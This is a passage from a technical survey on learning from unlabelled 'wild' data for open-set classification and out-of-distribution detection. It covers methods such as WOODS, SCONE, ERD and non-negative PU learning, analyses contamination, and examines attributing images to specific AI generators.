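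A compromise is to discard only the most harmful images. *Robust Semi-supervised Learning by Wisely Leveraging Open-set Data* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents WiseOpen, which compares the gradient of the loss for each wild image with the average gradient of the labelled images. It drops the images whose gradients are furthest from the average. SAL's filter makes a similar comparison, but SAL keeps the unusual images as outliers.

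Adding WiseOpen to OpenMatch produces small gains. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 120 known classes, the best of four variants raised accuracy on images of known classes from 47.3% to 49.8%. On CIFAR-100, with 100 labels per class, the best of the four raised it from 74.6% to 75.4%. Computing every gradient in every epoch increased training time from 11 to 43 hours. The variant that selects images by their loss took less than 12 hours and produced both of the best results.

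### Results from 2025 and 2026

Filtering has improved since OpenMatch. *Diversify and Conquer* (DAC, 2025) trains several prediction functions that differ from one another on the unlabelled data. If they disagree strongly about an image, DAC treats it as a likely unknown. DAC aims to detect unknowns even when the few available labels give little information about where the known classes end.

In *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared methods that filter out unknowns with methods that use them. They first tested on ImageNet-30, with 20 known classes, 10 unknown classes and labels for only 1% of the known images. Training on the labelled images alone gave 31.9% accuracy on known images, compared with 73.9% for FixMatch, 58.6% for OpenMatch, 85.2% for IOMatch and 86.4% for DAC. When the score also covered rejecting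 unknowns, DAC led IOMatch by 77.8% to 74.9%. On CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes and five labels per class, IOMatch classified known images better, but DAC still scored higher when rejection was included. So a good filter like DAC can compete with methods that use the unknowns.

Chen and colleagues argue that both approaches focus on the wrong images. They compared the gradient from each unlabelled image with the direction that would improve classification of the known classes. Gradients from images of unknown classes were mostly at right angles to this direction, so they added noise but did not consistently make classification worse. Gradients in the opposite direction tended to come from difficult images of known classes with wrong pseudo-labels.

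Their method leaves all the images in and corrects the gradient. Let g_s be the gradient from the labelled images in a training step and g_u the gradient from the unlabelled ones. If the two conflict, meaning that g_u · g_s is negative, the method replaces g_u with

g_u − (g_u · g_s / ‖g_s‖²) g_s

For example, if g_s is (1, 0) and g_u is (−2, 3), the corrected gradient is (0, 3). The correction removes the part of g_u that works against the labelled images and keeps the part at right angles to g_s. The guarantee holds for one small step at a time, and only for the weights to which the developer applies the correction.

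Adding the correction to OpenMatch, IOMatch and DAC usually helped a little, but the choice of base method mattered far more. The largest gain in accuracy on known images was two points, from 89.9% to 91.9% for IOMatch on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of more than one point over three runs. When the score also counted rejection of unknown images, OpenMatch gained 6.6 points on ImageNet-30 with 5% of the known images labelled, but DAC lost almost a point on CIFAR-100 with 50 known classes and five labels per class.

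### Separate answers for observed and unseen unknowns

An extra class trained on the wild set represents only the observed unknowns, and SSB's detector has the same limitation. The appendix to *SSB* reports results for 55 known classes from CIFAR-100 with 25 labels each. On observed unknowns, SSB has an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.545 for FixMatch. On unseen unknowns from other datasets, SSB's AUROC works out at 0.764, only slightly above FixMatch's 0.732.

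Engelbrecht and du Preez (2023), in *Open-Set Learning with Augmented Categories by Exploiting Unlabelled Data*, propose giving the two kinds of unknown different labels. Their scheme, Open-LACU, uses class K + 1 for observed unknowns and class K + 2 for unseen ones. The network has an output for K + 1 but not for K + 2, which is assigned when no output is confident enough. They considered using a separate detector for each kind, but an image that both detectors rejected would have no clear label.

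Training takes three steps:

1. Train a network to separate labelled images from wild ones, as in positive-unlabelled learning.
2. Take the 10% of wild images that look least like the labelled ones and label them as class K + 1.
3. Train a classifier with K + 1 outputs on all the labelled images, including the new labels, and use the remaining wild images for semi-supervised learning.

In use, the classifier gives its most likely class if the probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise answers K + 2.

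Engelbrecht and du Preez tested this with two, five or nine CIFAR-10 classes as known classes, the other CIFAR-10 classes as observed unknowns, and CIFAR-100 images as unseen unknowns. They repeated the test on handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the unseen unknowns. In the table, the F1 score measures how well the classifier handles the known classes and class K + 1. For each class, it combines the share of that class's images that the classifier finds with the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it. The AUROC measures how well the top probability separates unseen unknowns from everything else.

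| Known classes | π | CIFAR-10, F1 | CIFAR-10, AUROC for unseen | Digits, F1 | Digits, AUROC for unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

With two known digits, the classifier handled digits almost perfectly but was usually more confident about clothing than about digits, so the AUROC was far below chance. Engelbrecht and du Preez blame the simple network they used for digits. They also suspect that the AUROC rises with the number of known classes because class K + 1 then covers fewer kinds of things. With two known digits, that class covers the other eight and may have become a general category for anything that isn't one of the two. The classifier would then assign a shirt to it with high confidence. It would still be rejecting the shirt, but under the wrong label, and the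 AUROC does not distinguish this from accepting the shirt as a known digit.

The CIFAR-10 figures are probably optimistic. The classifier swung from epoch to epoch between doing well on the known classes and doing well on class K + 1, and the table shows the best result from the last 50 epochs. Engelbrecht and du Preez attribute the swings to errors in the second training step, which labels some images from known classes as K + 1.

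## What harm do target-class samples in the wild set do?

Engelbrecht and du Preez's method mistakenly labels some known images in the wild set as new. A method that treats the whole wild set as unknown mislabels every known image in it. This label noise in the wild set goes in one direction only: no unknown image gets a known-class label.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier that recognises a single target class and treats every wild image as non-target. Let ρ be the share of the wild set that comes from the target. In Thieu and colleagues' wild set, the target, DALL·E 3, is one of 14 sources, so ρ is 1/14. WOODS accepts images of any known class, so every known image counts as a target and ρ is 1 − π.

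### What the best possible classifier predicts

Let n(x) be the probability of "non-target" that the classifier predicts for x. With cross-entropy, the training loss is

L = q · average over labelled target images of [−log(1 − n(x))] + (1 − q) · average over labelled non-target images of [−log n(x)] + λ · average over wild images of [−log n(x)]

Here q is the weight of the labelled target data and λ is the weight of the wild set. Take a kind of image that only the target produces. The labelled examples enter the loss as "target" with weight q, and the wild ones enter it as "non-target" with weight λρ. Their combined loss is proportional to −q log(1 − n) − λρ log n, which is lowest at

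n = λρ / (q + λρ)

With q = 0.5 and λ = 1, this is 0.125 for ρ = 1/14 and 0.5 for ρ = 1/2. Without target images in the wild set, it would be 0.

For images that other sources also produce, it is simpler to work with the odds:

n(x) / (1 − n(x)) = clean odds + λρ/q

The clean odds are the odds the best classifier would predict if the wild set contained no target images but was otherwise unchanged. The table shows how the contamination changes n(x), again with q = 0.5 and λ = 1.

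| n(x) without contamination | ρ = 1/14 | ρ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The contamination adds the same constant to the odds of every image, so the order of the images stays the same, but a fixed threshold can stop working. Suppose the classifier accepts an image as the target if n(x) is below 0.5. At ρ = 1/14, this works almost as well as it does without contamination. At ρ = 1/2, no image scores below 0.5, so the classifier rejects everything.

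AUROC does not reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the target and the other sources never produce similar images, the ideal classifier for ρ = 1/2 gives every target image a score of 0.5 and every other image a score of 1. Its AUROC is 1, yet it recognises no target images at the usual threshold. FPR95 does not reveal the problem either, because computing it involves choosing a new threshold on known images. A developer can likewise choose the threshold on labelled target images that the classifier was not trained on.

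Menon and colleagues first proved in 2015 that optimising AUROC on contaminated data leads to the same detector as optimising it on clean data, according to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019). The same holds for the balanced error, which is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. For the ordinary error rate, the developer must also know the contamination shares and how common the target will be in use, according to *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021).

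### Why real networks rank images worse

These results describe a classifier with unlimited data. With limited data, contamination also hurts the ranking, partly because it dilutes the signal. A formula in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) relates the contaminated AUROC to the clean one. For clean target labels and a wild set with a share ρ of target images, it gives

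AUROC of target against wild = (1 − ρ) · AUROC of target against non-target + ρ/2

A detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.92 against a wild set with ρ = 1/14, 0.73 with ρ = 1/2, and 0.52 with ρ = 0.95. At ρ = 0.95, a second detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score only 0.0025 lower, so sampling error can easily reverse their ranking. The corresponding error bound contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ), which is the same as the 1/π penalty when every known class counts as a target.

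A flexible network can also memorise the wrong labels. In an extreme form of memorisation, a classifier gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. With 1,000 labelled target images and another 500 in the wild set, about a third of new target images would most closely match a wild image, and the classifier would reject them. Even if it made no errors on non-target images, its AUROC would be 0.83, compared with 1 for the ideal classifier.

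Networks usually learn wrong labels late in training. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, trained a network on house numbers, with the digits 0 to 4 as known classes, and gave every image in the wild set the same artificial label. The network learned this label quickly for the unknown digits but much later for the known ones, because the labelled data contained similar images with the right labels. After seven epochs, its accuracy on held-out known digits began to fall, a sign that it was memorising the wrong labels. A developer can limit the damage by stopping training when this accuracy starts to fall, which takes only known images to detect.

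### How WOODS performs as contamination increases

Katz-Samuels and colleagues measured the effect of contamination using CIFAR-100 as the known data and 300,000 random web images as the source of unknowns. The table gives FPR95 in percent on other images from the same web collection, so the test unknowns are observed ones.

| π | Known share of the wild set | Outlier exposure | Energy-based training | WOODS |
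|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 44.29 | 43.42 | 45.61 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 53.70 | 48.12 | 45.00 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 65.40 | 56.07 | 49.87 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 72.18 | 64.24 | 55.51 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 75.33 | 66.91 | 62.48 |

With a clean set of outliers, WOODS has no advantage. When half the wild images are from known classes, outlier exposure gets nine points worse while WOODS stays the same. The gap between them peaks at almost 17 points at π = 0.1, then narrows to 13 at π = 0.05. AUROC also falls more for outlier exposure (from 0.904 to 0.772) than for WOODS (from 0.898 to 0.829).

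These error rates are all much higher than the 11.5% that WOODS averaged in the main test, where each wild set contained one kind of unknown, such as house numbers or textures. Random web images have less in common with each other, and some probably resemble the CIFAR-100 classes.

As π falls from 1.0 to 0.05, the wild set contains both more mislabelled images and fewer unknown ones. Each training step uses 128 wild images, and the number of unknowns among them drops from 128 to about six. The WOODS loss is designed so that known images in the wild set don't change the ideal solution, but WOODS's FPR95 still rose by 17 points. The shortage of unknowns probably caused much of that rise and part of the 31-point rise for outlier exposure.

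A cleaner experiment would add known images while keeping the number of unknown ones fixed. Like the WOODS test, *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) does not do this. It raises the known share of an auxiliary outlier set from 0 to 50% but keeps the total at 50,000 images, so at 50% the set contains half as many outliers.

### Correcting the loss

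WOODS deals with contamination by limiting how many labelled known images the detector may reject. SAL removes most of the known images from the wild set before training, although about a third of the images it selects at π = 0.1 are still known. Another option is to keep the whole wild set and subtract the expected effect of the known images from the loss, as in positive-unlabelled learning.

As with Zhang and colleagues' estimator for new classes, a network that memorises its training data can make the result negative. Suppose half the wild images come from the target, and each error counts as a loss of 1. The network might accept all the labelled target images but only 10% of the wild ones. If every wild image is labelled "non-target", the average loss on the wild set is then 0.1. The target images are expected to contribute 0.5 × 1 to that loss, because the network accepts all the labelled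 ones. The result is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which is impossible for an error rate. A classifier that really accepted all target images would accept at least half of the wild set.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, replace negative values with zero:

R = ρ · E_target[ℓ(x, target)] + max(0, E_wild[ℓ(x, non-target)] − ρ · E_target[ℓ(x, non-target)])

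E_target is the average over the labelled target samples, E_wild is the average over the wild samples, and ℓ(x, y) is the loss when y is the right answer for x. During training, the algorithm computes the difference for each small batch and, if it is negative, takes a step that increases it, which partly undoes the memorisation. Replacing negative values with zero makes the estimate too high on average, but Kiryo and colleagues prove that this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grows, provided the true loss on non-target samples is above zero.

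One test used CIFAR-10, with vehicles as the target class and animals as the non-target class. The training data were 1,000 labelled vehicles and the full training set as unlabelled data. The uncorrected estimator overfitted badly, but the non-negative estimator did not. The non-negative estimator also beat an ordinary classifier trained on the 1,000 vehicles and about 560 labelled animals. Unlabelled data can therefore be more useful than a small number of labelled non-targets, at least when the two classes are as different as vehicles and animals.

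Unlike WOODS and SAL, the method requires a value for ρ. Kiryo and colleagues tested values between 80% and 120% of the true one and, like Zhang and colleagues, found that underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On CIFAR-10, the best result came from an estimate 20% too high. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a larger ρ triggers the correction more often, which limits overfitting. Using ρ lets the method estimate the real error rate, so a fixed threshold keeps its meaning.

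ρ can also change when a developer labels part of the wild set. Suppose 500 of 1,000 wild images come from the target, and the developer labels 200 of these and moves them to the labelled data. The wild set then has 300 target images out of 800, so ρ drops from 50% to 37.5%. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025) calls this "internal label shift" and found that earlier comparisons had not accounted for it. It also found that many positive-unlabelled methods are tuned using labelled negatives, which a developer in this situation does not have.

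Researchers are still modifying the non-negative estimator. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) replaces the cut-off at zero with a smoother correction, and *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the estimator to rare classes and to positives that closely resemble negatives.

### Training several networks to disagree

Țifrea and colleagues use early stopping differently. Their method, ERD, labels every wild image as one known class, say "cat", and continues training a classifier on the labelled and wild images together. If training stops early enough, the network still classifies a dog in the wild set as a dog, because the labelled set contains many dogs. The labelled set has no images of unknown classes, so the network learns to classify those as cats. ERD trains two more networks the same way, labelling the wild images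 "ship" for one and "frog" for the other. The three networks' predictions match on known classes and differ on unknown ones, so the detection score is the average difference between their predicted probabilities.

They prove that a suitable stopping point exists for a small two-layer network on clustered data with limited label noise in each cluster. For larger networks, the evidence is experimental. The table shows AUROC for wild sets that were half known and half unknown. In each row, half of a dataset's classes are known and the other half are observed unknowns.

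| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble, no wild set | Non-negative estimator | Known-versus-wild classifier, stopped early | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The non-negative estimator did best on house numbers but was close to random guessing on CIFAR-100, even though Țifrea and colleagues gave it the true mixing ratio. Its task on CIFAR-10 was much harder than in the test by Kiryo and colleagues, where it had to tell vehicles from animals. Here it had to treat cars as known and trucks as unknown, and cats as known and dogs as unknown. The estimator also merges all known classes into one, so it doesn't use their labels. The known-versus-wild classifier doesn't use them either, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than an ensemble that had no wild data.

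ERD still makes many errors. When it caught 95% of the unknown images, it also rejected 43% of the known images on CIFAR-10 and 59% on CIFAR-100. It also has to train on a batch of wild data before it can detect the unknowns in that batch, so it suits a weekly review of hospital X-rays better than real-time decisions.

### When the known images in the wild set look different

So far, the target images in the wild set have come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The night-time camera described earlier breaks this assumption. If night-time photographs are ten times as common among the target images in the wild set as among the labelled ones, the odds for a night-time target image rise from λρ/q to 10λρ/q. With ρ = 1/14, q = 0.5 and λ = 1, n(x) is 0.59 instead of 0.125. If the labelled data has no night-time photographs, n(x) is 1, and the classifier cannot distinguish the target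 at night from a non-target.

This error does change the order of the images, so choosing a new threshold doesn't help. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that the order stays the same under many kinds of label noise that vary from image to image. But noise that affects almost all night-time target images and few daytime ones can reverse it.

A developer can correct for labelled data that covers every kind of target image but in the wrong proportions. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) does so by estimating how likely each sample is to have a label. Adding random errors to these estimates, with a standard deviation of up to 0.15, made little difference on several datasets. But this kind of correction isn't possible for a kind of target image that has no labelled examples.

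Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, address that situation for classifiers with several known classes. They split the wild set into three parts:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_in + π_c P_covariate + π_s P_semantic

P_covariate contains known classes that look different from the labelled images, and P_semantic contains unknown classes. In their main test, half of the wild images are CIFAR-10 photographs with added visual noise (π_c = 0.5), and a tenth show unknown classes (π_s = 0.1). (The caption of their main results table swaps these two numbers.)

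WOODS performs poorly on such data. It trains the detector to reject as many wild images as possible while accepting 95% of the labelled ones. The noisy photographs have no labels, so they don't count towards the 95%. Training therefore raises their energy by lowering all their logits, which also makes the classifier more likely to choose the wrong class.

Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, differs from WOODS only in requiring labelled images to have an energy below a negative margin η, rather than just below 0. The boundary for rejecting an image stays at 0, so the margin moves labelled images further from it. If the network gives noisy photographs similar features to the labelled images, the noisy photographs also move further from the boundary.

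A proposition states this precisely for two known classes. Suppose that every noisy image is within a distance δ of a labelled image of the same class in feature space, that the difference between the two logits changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that all labelled images meet both constraints. Then the network is guaranteed to classify the noisy images correctly if η is below −log 2 − Lδ/2, because the labelled images are then so far from the boundary between the classes that any image within δ of one is on the same side.

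The proposition also states that the detector accepts the noisy images, but this follows trivially from how Bai and colleagues simplify the proof. They make the two logits equal and opposite, so the energy never exceeds −log 2 and the detector accepts every input, including unknowns. Only experiments can show whether SCONE accepts noisy images while still rejecting unknown ones.

The table gives results with house numbers as the unknowns, and η = −10 for SCONE.

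| Method | Accuracy on noisy images | Accuracy on clean images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no wild set | 75.05% | 94.84% | 35.59% |
| Outlier exposure | 37.61% | 94.68% | 0.84% |
| Energy-based training | 20.74% | 90.22% | 0.86% |
| WOODS | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% |
| SCONE | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% |

Using the wild set made the three older methods much worse at classifying noisy images than a classifier that had never seen it. A developer who checked only FPR95 and accuracy on clean images would notice little of this. WOODS's accuracy on noisy images fell as their share of the wild set grew, from 76% with none to 66% at a fifth and 53% at half.

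SCONE reverses the effect, but it accepts five times as many unknown images as WOODS. The margin η controls this trade-off. At η = −2, accuracy on noisy images was only 58% and FPR95 was 3.2%. At η = −20, accuracy was the same as at −10, but FPR95 rose to 19%. On ImageNet-100, with photographs of plants as the unknowns, SCONE raised accuracy on noisy images from 44% to 65% and FPR95 from 10.5% to 27.1%.

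When the unknowns were cropped scene photographs, SCONE detected them slightly worse than the energy score did without a wild set, with an FPR95 of 10.2% compared with 8.3%. The accuracy figures count an image as correct if its top class is right, even if the detector would reject it, so they don't measure how many noisy images SCONE would wrongly reject in use.

### Wrong labels within the known data

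Everything above assumes that the labelled data is correct. Labelling errors within the known classes, such as cats labelled "dog", are a separate problem that arises even without a wild set. These errors don't mix up known and unknown classes, but they make the classifier learn each known class less accurately, and most detection scores depend on how well it has learned them.

Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, randomly changed a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels and measured the average FPR95 across six datasets of unknowns.

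| Method | Clean labels | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 56.43 | 60.42 | 62.63 | 76.14 |
| Energy score | 39.15 | 60.37 | 62.08 | 76.07 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 21.06 | 33.84 | 36.38 | 49.70 |
| CM | 18.32 | 18.50 | 23.90 | 31.35 |
| NOODLE | 14.42 | 13.26 | 19.62 | 27.34 |

When one label in ten was wrong, the energy score's FPR95 rose by 21 points. CM, a training method designed for wrong labels, estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each of the others and adjusts the loss accordingly. Al Azad and Ibrahim's own method, NOODLE, adds a second step, which keeps the part of the features that follows a few shared patterns, roughly one per class, and penalises the rest. In this comparison, both methods use the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour as the score, though some versions of NOODLE use the Mahalanobis distance instead.

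NOODLE also did best when the wrong labels came from paid annotators' mistakes. With about 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, its FPR95 was 27.9%, compared with 30.9% for the best existing detector. The comparison somewhat favours NOODLE, because the main tables show its best version for each dataset. Two of the competing detectors had an FPR95 of at least 98% even with clean labels, so wrong labels cannot explain their failure.

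A training method can cope well with wrong labels and still produce a poor detector. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods. With half of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, six of them classified between 75% and 79% of the test images correctly, but their AUROC on unknown classes similar to the known ones ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.77. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but this gap is large.

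Mao and colleagues trace the problem to known images that the classifier gets wrong with low confidence, because their scores overlap with those of unknown images. They call this "uncertainty collapse". When the method DivideMix was trained on wrong labels instead of clean ones, its AUROC for separating misclassified known images from unknowns fell from about 0.71 to 0.50, even though it misclassified fewer images. The pattern didn't hold on a large set of food photographs with real labelling errors, where RRL, the method with the AUROC of 0.48, had both the highest accuracy and the best detection.

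## Can wild data help to tell which model made an image?

A company that runs an image generator may want to know whether a picture came from its own model. It has plenty of its own images, but it will never have labelled images from every competitor. Thieu and colleagues use DALL·E 3 as the company's model. They train a classifier on a few hundred labelled images, then continue training it on a wild set that includes unlabelled images from other generators and from DALL·E 3.

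### The classifier and its training

The classifier uses features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers, called features. Training moves a picture's features closer to those of its caption and further from those of other captions. The image features therefore capture much of what a caption would mention, such as subject and style, but they also keep some traces of how the picture was made.

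Thieu and colleagues leave the image encoder unchanged. For each image x it produces 768 numbers, written z, and the classifier computes

n(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

As before, n(x) is the predicted probability of "non-target". Training sets only the 768 weights in w and the constant b.

The labelled data consists of 200 images from DALL·E 3 and 67 each from the generators Wukong, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The wild set is the one from the first section, with 938 images from 14 sources. Its ten unknown sources are real photographs from ImageNet and the generators ADM, BigGAN, GLIDE, VQDM, LDM, DALL·E 2, Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion XL.

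The motivation for the method is that unlabelled images are plentiful on the internet, but this wild set comes from research collections, with an equal number of images from every source. A set gathered from the internet would be much less balanced.

Training has two stages. The first uses only the labelled images and ends with an average loss ℓ₀. The second stage solves a constrained problem modelled on WOODS:

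- minimise the average of −log n(x) over the wild images,
- while keeping the average loss on the labelled images at or below 2ℓ₀.

The first line treats every wild image as non-target. As in WOODS, the limit stops the classifier from rejecting everything. During training, WOODS adjusts the penalty for breaking its limits, but Thieu and colleagues minimise a weighted sum, labelled loss + λ · wild loss, and choose λ so that the labelled loss stays close to the limit.

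The limit protects the target well only when the first classifier is already good. DALL·E 3 images make up half of the labelled set, and each one with n(x) above 0.5 has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If ℓ₀ were 0.05, the limit would be 0.1, and at most 29% of the labelled DALL·E 3 images could have n(x) above 0.5. If ℓ₀ were above 0.17, the classifier could reject all of them without exceeding the limit.

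Thieu and colleagues argue that training is stable partly because a linear classifier has little capacity. It does have less capacity than a deep network, but the training set is also small. The labelled and wild sets together contain 1,339 points, and a linear classifier with 769 adjustable numbers can fit almost any labelling of that many points, unless they line up in some special way. It could therefore memorise the wrong labels on the 67 wild DALL·E 3 images. The limit on the labelled loss and early stopping on held-out data help to prevent this.

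### Results on the hard generators

Thieu and colleagues test pseudo-labelling, the technique behind FixMatch, as an alternative. The classifier labels every wild image on which it is at least 90% confident, retrains with those labels, and repeats this until no remaining image reaches that threshold. Unlike the constrained method, pseudo-labelling can label a wild DALL·E 3 image correctly.

The table shows average precision for telling DALL·E 3 from one other generator at a time, with 600 test images from each.

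| Other generator | Where it appears in training | No wild data | Pseudo-labelling | Constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong | Labelled and wild | 0.9959 | 0.9967 | 0.9936 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Labelled and wild | 0.9848 | 0.9882 | 0.9866 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Labelled and wild | 0.9974 | 0.9979 | 0.9957 |
| Midjourney | Wild only | 0.9198 | 0.9328 | 0.9346 |
| Firefly | Wild only | 0.9284 | 0.9436 | 0.9472 |
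| Stable Diffusion XL | Wild only | 0.8604 | 0.8927 | 0.9015 |
| Average of the last three | | 0.9029 | 0.9230 | 0.9278 |

The wild set helped most with Stable Diffusion XL. Without it, the classifier scored the Stable Diffusion XL image as more like DALL·E 3 than the real DALL·E 3 image was in 14% of pairs. The constrained method reduced this to 10%.

Pseudo-labelling achieved about four fifths of the gain in average precision. As with FixMatch, its weakness is confident mistakes, such as a Midjourney image labelled "DALL·E 3", which the constrained method would push in the right direction. The difference between the two methods is only 0.005, and the table doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. With 600 images on each side, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.009. Testing both methods on the same images cancels some of that error, but their ranking could easily be due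 to chance.

Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion XL are all in the wild set, so they are observed unknowns, although Thieu and colleagues call them "unseen" generators. The gain may come from learning what these three generators produce, or from seeing a wider range of images. Thieu and colleagues suggest that both contribute, but the table can't separate the two effects because it includes no generator that was missing from the wild set.

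It is also unclear why these generators are hard. Thieu and colleagues suggest that they may share components, training data or style with DALL·E 3, which nobody outside the companies can check. Another possible explanation is that the images come from different collections. The Wukong and Stable Diffusion 1.5 images come from GenImage, which follows the object classes of ImageNet, according to *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*. The DALL·E 3 images come from a separate collection, so a classifier could partly separate them by subject. The Firefly and Stable Diffusion XL images come from a third collection, Synthbuster, as do some of the images from Midjourney and from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did slightly worse than the closely related 1.5. This doesn't prove that the collection matters more than the generator, but a test with the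 same prompts for every generator would rule out the collection as a cause.

In further experiments, larger wild sets gave moderate additional gains, with diminishing returns. Wild data still helped when the labelled set had thousands of images per generator, and even when the labelled set included Midjourney. Raising the limit from twice to three times the original loss improved results on the hard generators but slightly worsened them on some others.

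Thieu and colleagues do not compare their method with an earlier one for the same task. They say that no directly comparable baseline exists, since none combines a single target, unknown generators and wild data. But *Which Model Generated This Image?* (2024) had already tested a CLIP-based classifier, OCC-CLIP, on 200 DALL·E 3 images made from 103 photo captions. OCC-CLIP alters some of its non-target images so that they lie close to the boundary of the target's distribution, instead of using wild images. Testing the two methods side by side would show whether real wild images help more than altered ones.

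### When half the wild set comes from the target

Thieu and colleagues also varied ρ, the share of DALL·E 3 images in the wild set, up to about half. They report that wild data still improved average precision and AUROC on the hard generators, and that performance on the labelled generators held up.

The constraint helps to explain this. In the ideal case worked out earlier, the damage to target images depends on λρ, the total weight of the mislabelled images. If ρ rises from 1/14 to 1/2, λ must fall to a seventh of its value to keep the damage the same. The total weight of the correctly labelled wild images, λ(1 − ρ), then falls to a thirteenth of its value. Under this method, a heavily contaminated wild set should therefore do little harm, but it should also help less.

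Neither average precision nor AUROC would reveal a shifted threshold, so these results don't show how well the classifier gives yes-or-no answers.

### Rejecting unknown generators without wild data

A classifier that identifies the generator can also reject images on which it has low confidence, without a wild set. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) cut each image into 64 × 64 pixel squares, ran a small network on the raw pixels of each square, and averaged the logits. They trained on 17 of 27 generators, held out the other ten, and repeated this with five random splits. The classifier identified the correct generator for 95.8% of images from known generators.

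Their main measure is AU-OSCR, the area under the open-set classification rate curve. For each threshold τ, the curve plots two shares against each other:

- the share of *known* images that the classifier both accepts at τ and attributes to the right generator,
- the share of *unknown* images that it accepts at τ.

The area equals the probability that a random known image gets the right label and also scores higher than a random unknown one, so AU-OSCR can never exceed AUROC. In the earlier example with 20 known and five unknown images, AUROC was 0.95 because the known image scored higher in 95 of 100 pairs. If the classifier assigned one of the 18 top-scoring images to the wrong generator, that image's five pairs would no longer count, and AU-OSCR would be 0.90.

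Livne and colleagues measured an average AU-OSCR of 0.875 and an AUROC of 0.896. These are close together, so most of the errors come from accepting unknown images and few from confusing the known generators. The rejection rates are less impressive. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known images, the classifier rejected only about 52% of images from held-out generators, which makes FPR95 about 48%. The rates varied enormously:

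| Held-out generator | Share of its images rejected |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 84% |
| Flux.1 Dev | 49% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41% |
| Four fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion XL | 8–37% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |

Livne and colleagues emphasise that rejection is weakest for fine-tuned versions of known models, which are existing models trained a little further. Their images carry traces of the original model, so the classifier confidently attributes them to a related model. But the two lowest rejection rates are for Midjourney 6 and DALL·E 3. Midjourney 6 also had a relative among the known generators, Midjourney 7. DALL·E 3 had no close relative there, yet the classifier accepted 97% of its images, a higher rate than it is meant to accept from known generators.

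Unlabelled images could help to reveal a new generator. In one of the five splits, Livne and colleagues grouped images from the ten held-out generators by the classifier's internal features, without using labels. The DALL·E 3 images formed a clean group of their own, so their features were distinctive even though the classifier's confidence did not show that they came from an unknown generator. A developer with a batch of unlabelled images could therefore notice a new group that no single image would reveal. The test was easier than grouping real wild data because it included no images from known generators.

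The choice of features also matters. Livne and colleagues compared several types on images from 25 generators given the same captions, with 75 training images per generator. Raw pixels gave 91.3% accuracy and CLIP features gave 55.6%. The classifier relied mostly on fine texture. When the researchers added the fine texture of one generator's images to real photographs, the classifier increasingly attributed the photographs to that generator. CLIP features seem to lose much of this texture, which may limit how much any wild set can help Thieu and colleagues' classifier.

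CLIP did better in *Face-trace* (Infantino, Schiavella and Amerini, 2026), which used it to attribute synthetic faces to ten known generators. Accuracy was 98.3%, even though all the images show the same kind of subject. About ten of the 25 generators in the other test share a component, which makes them harder to tell apart.

### Grouping the rejected images

Infantino and colleagues go one step further and sort the rejected faces by source. Their classifier uses features from I-JEPA, a network that learned to predict hidden parts of images, and rejects faces with high energy. They set the threshold using known generators only. The classifier kept 94.5% of faces from known generators and rejected 48.0% of those from ten held-out ones, with an AUROC of 0.886. (The dataset is called WILD, but the held-out faces play no part in training, so it is not a wild set.)

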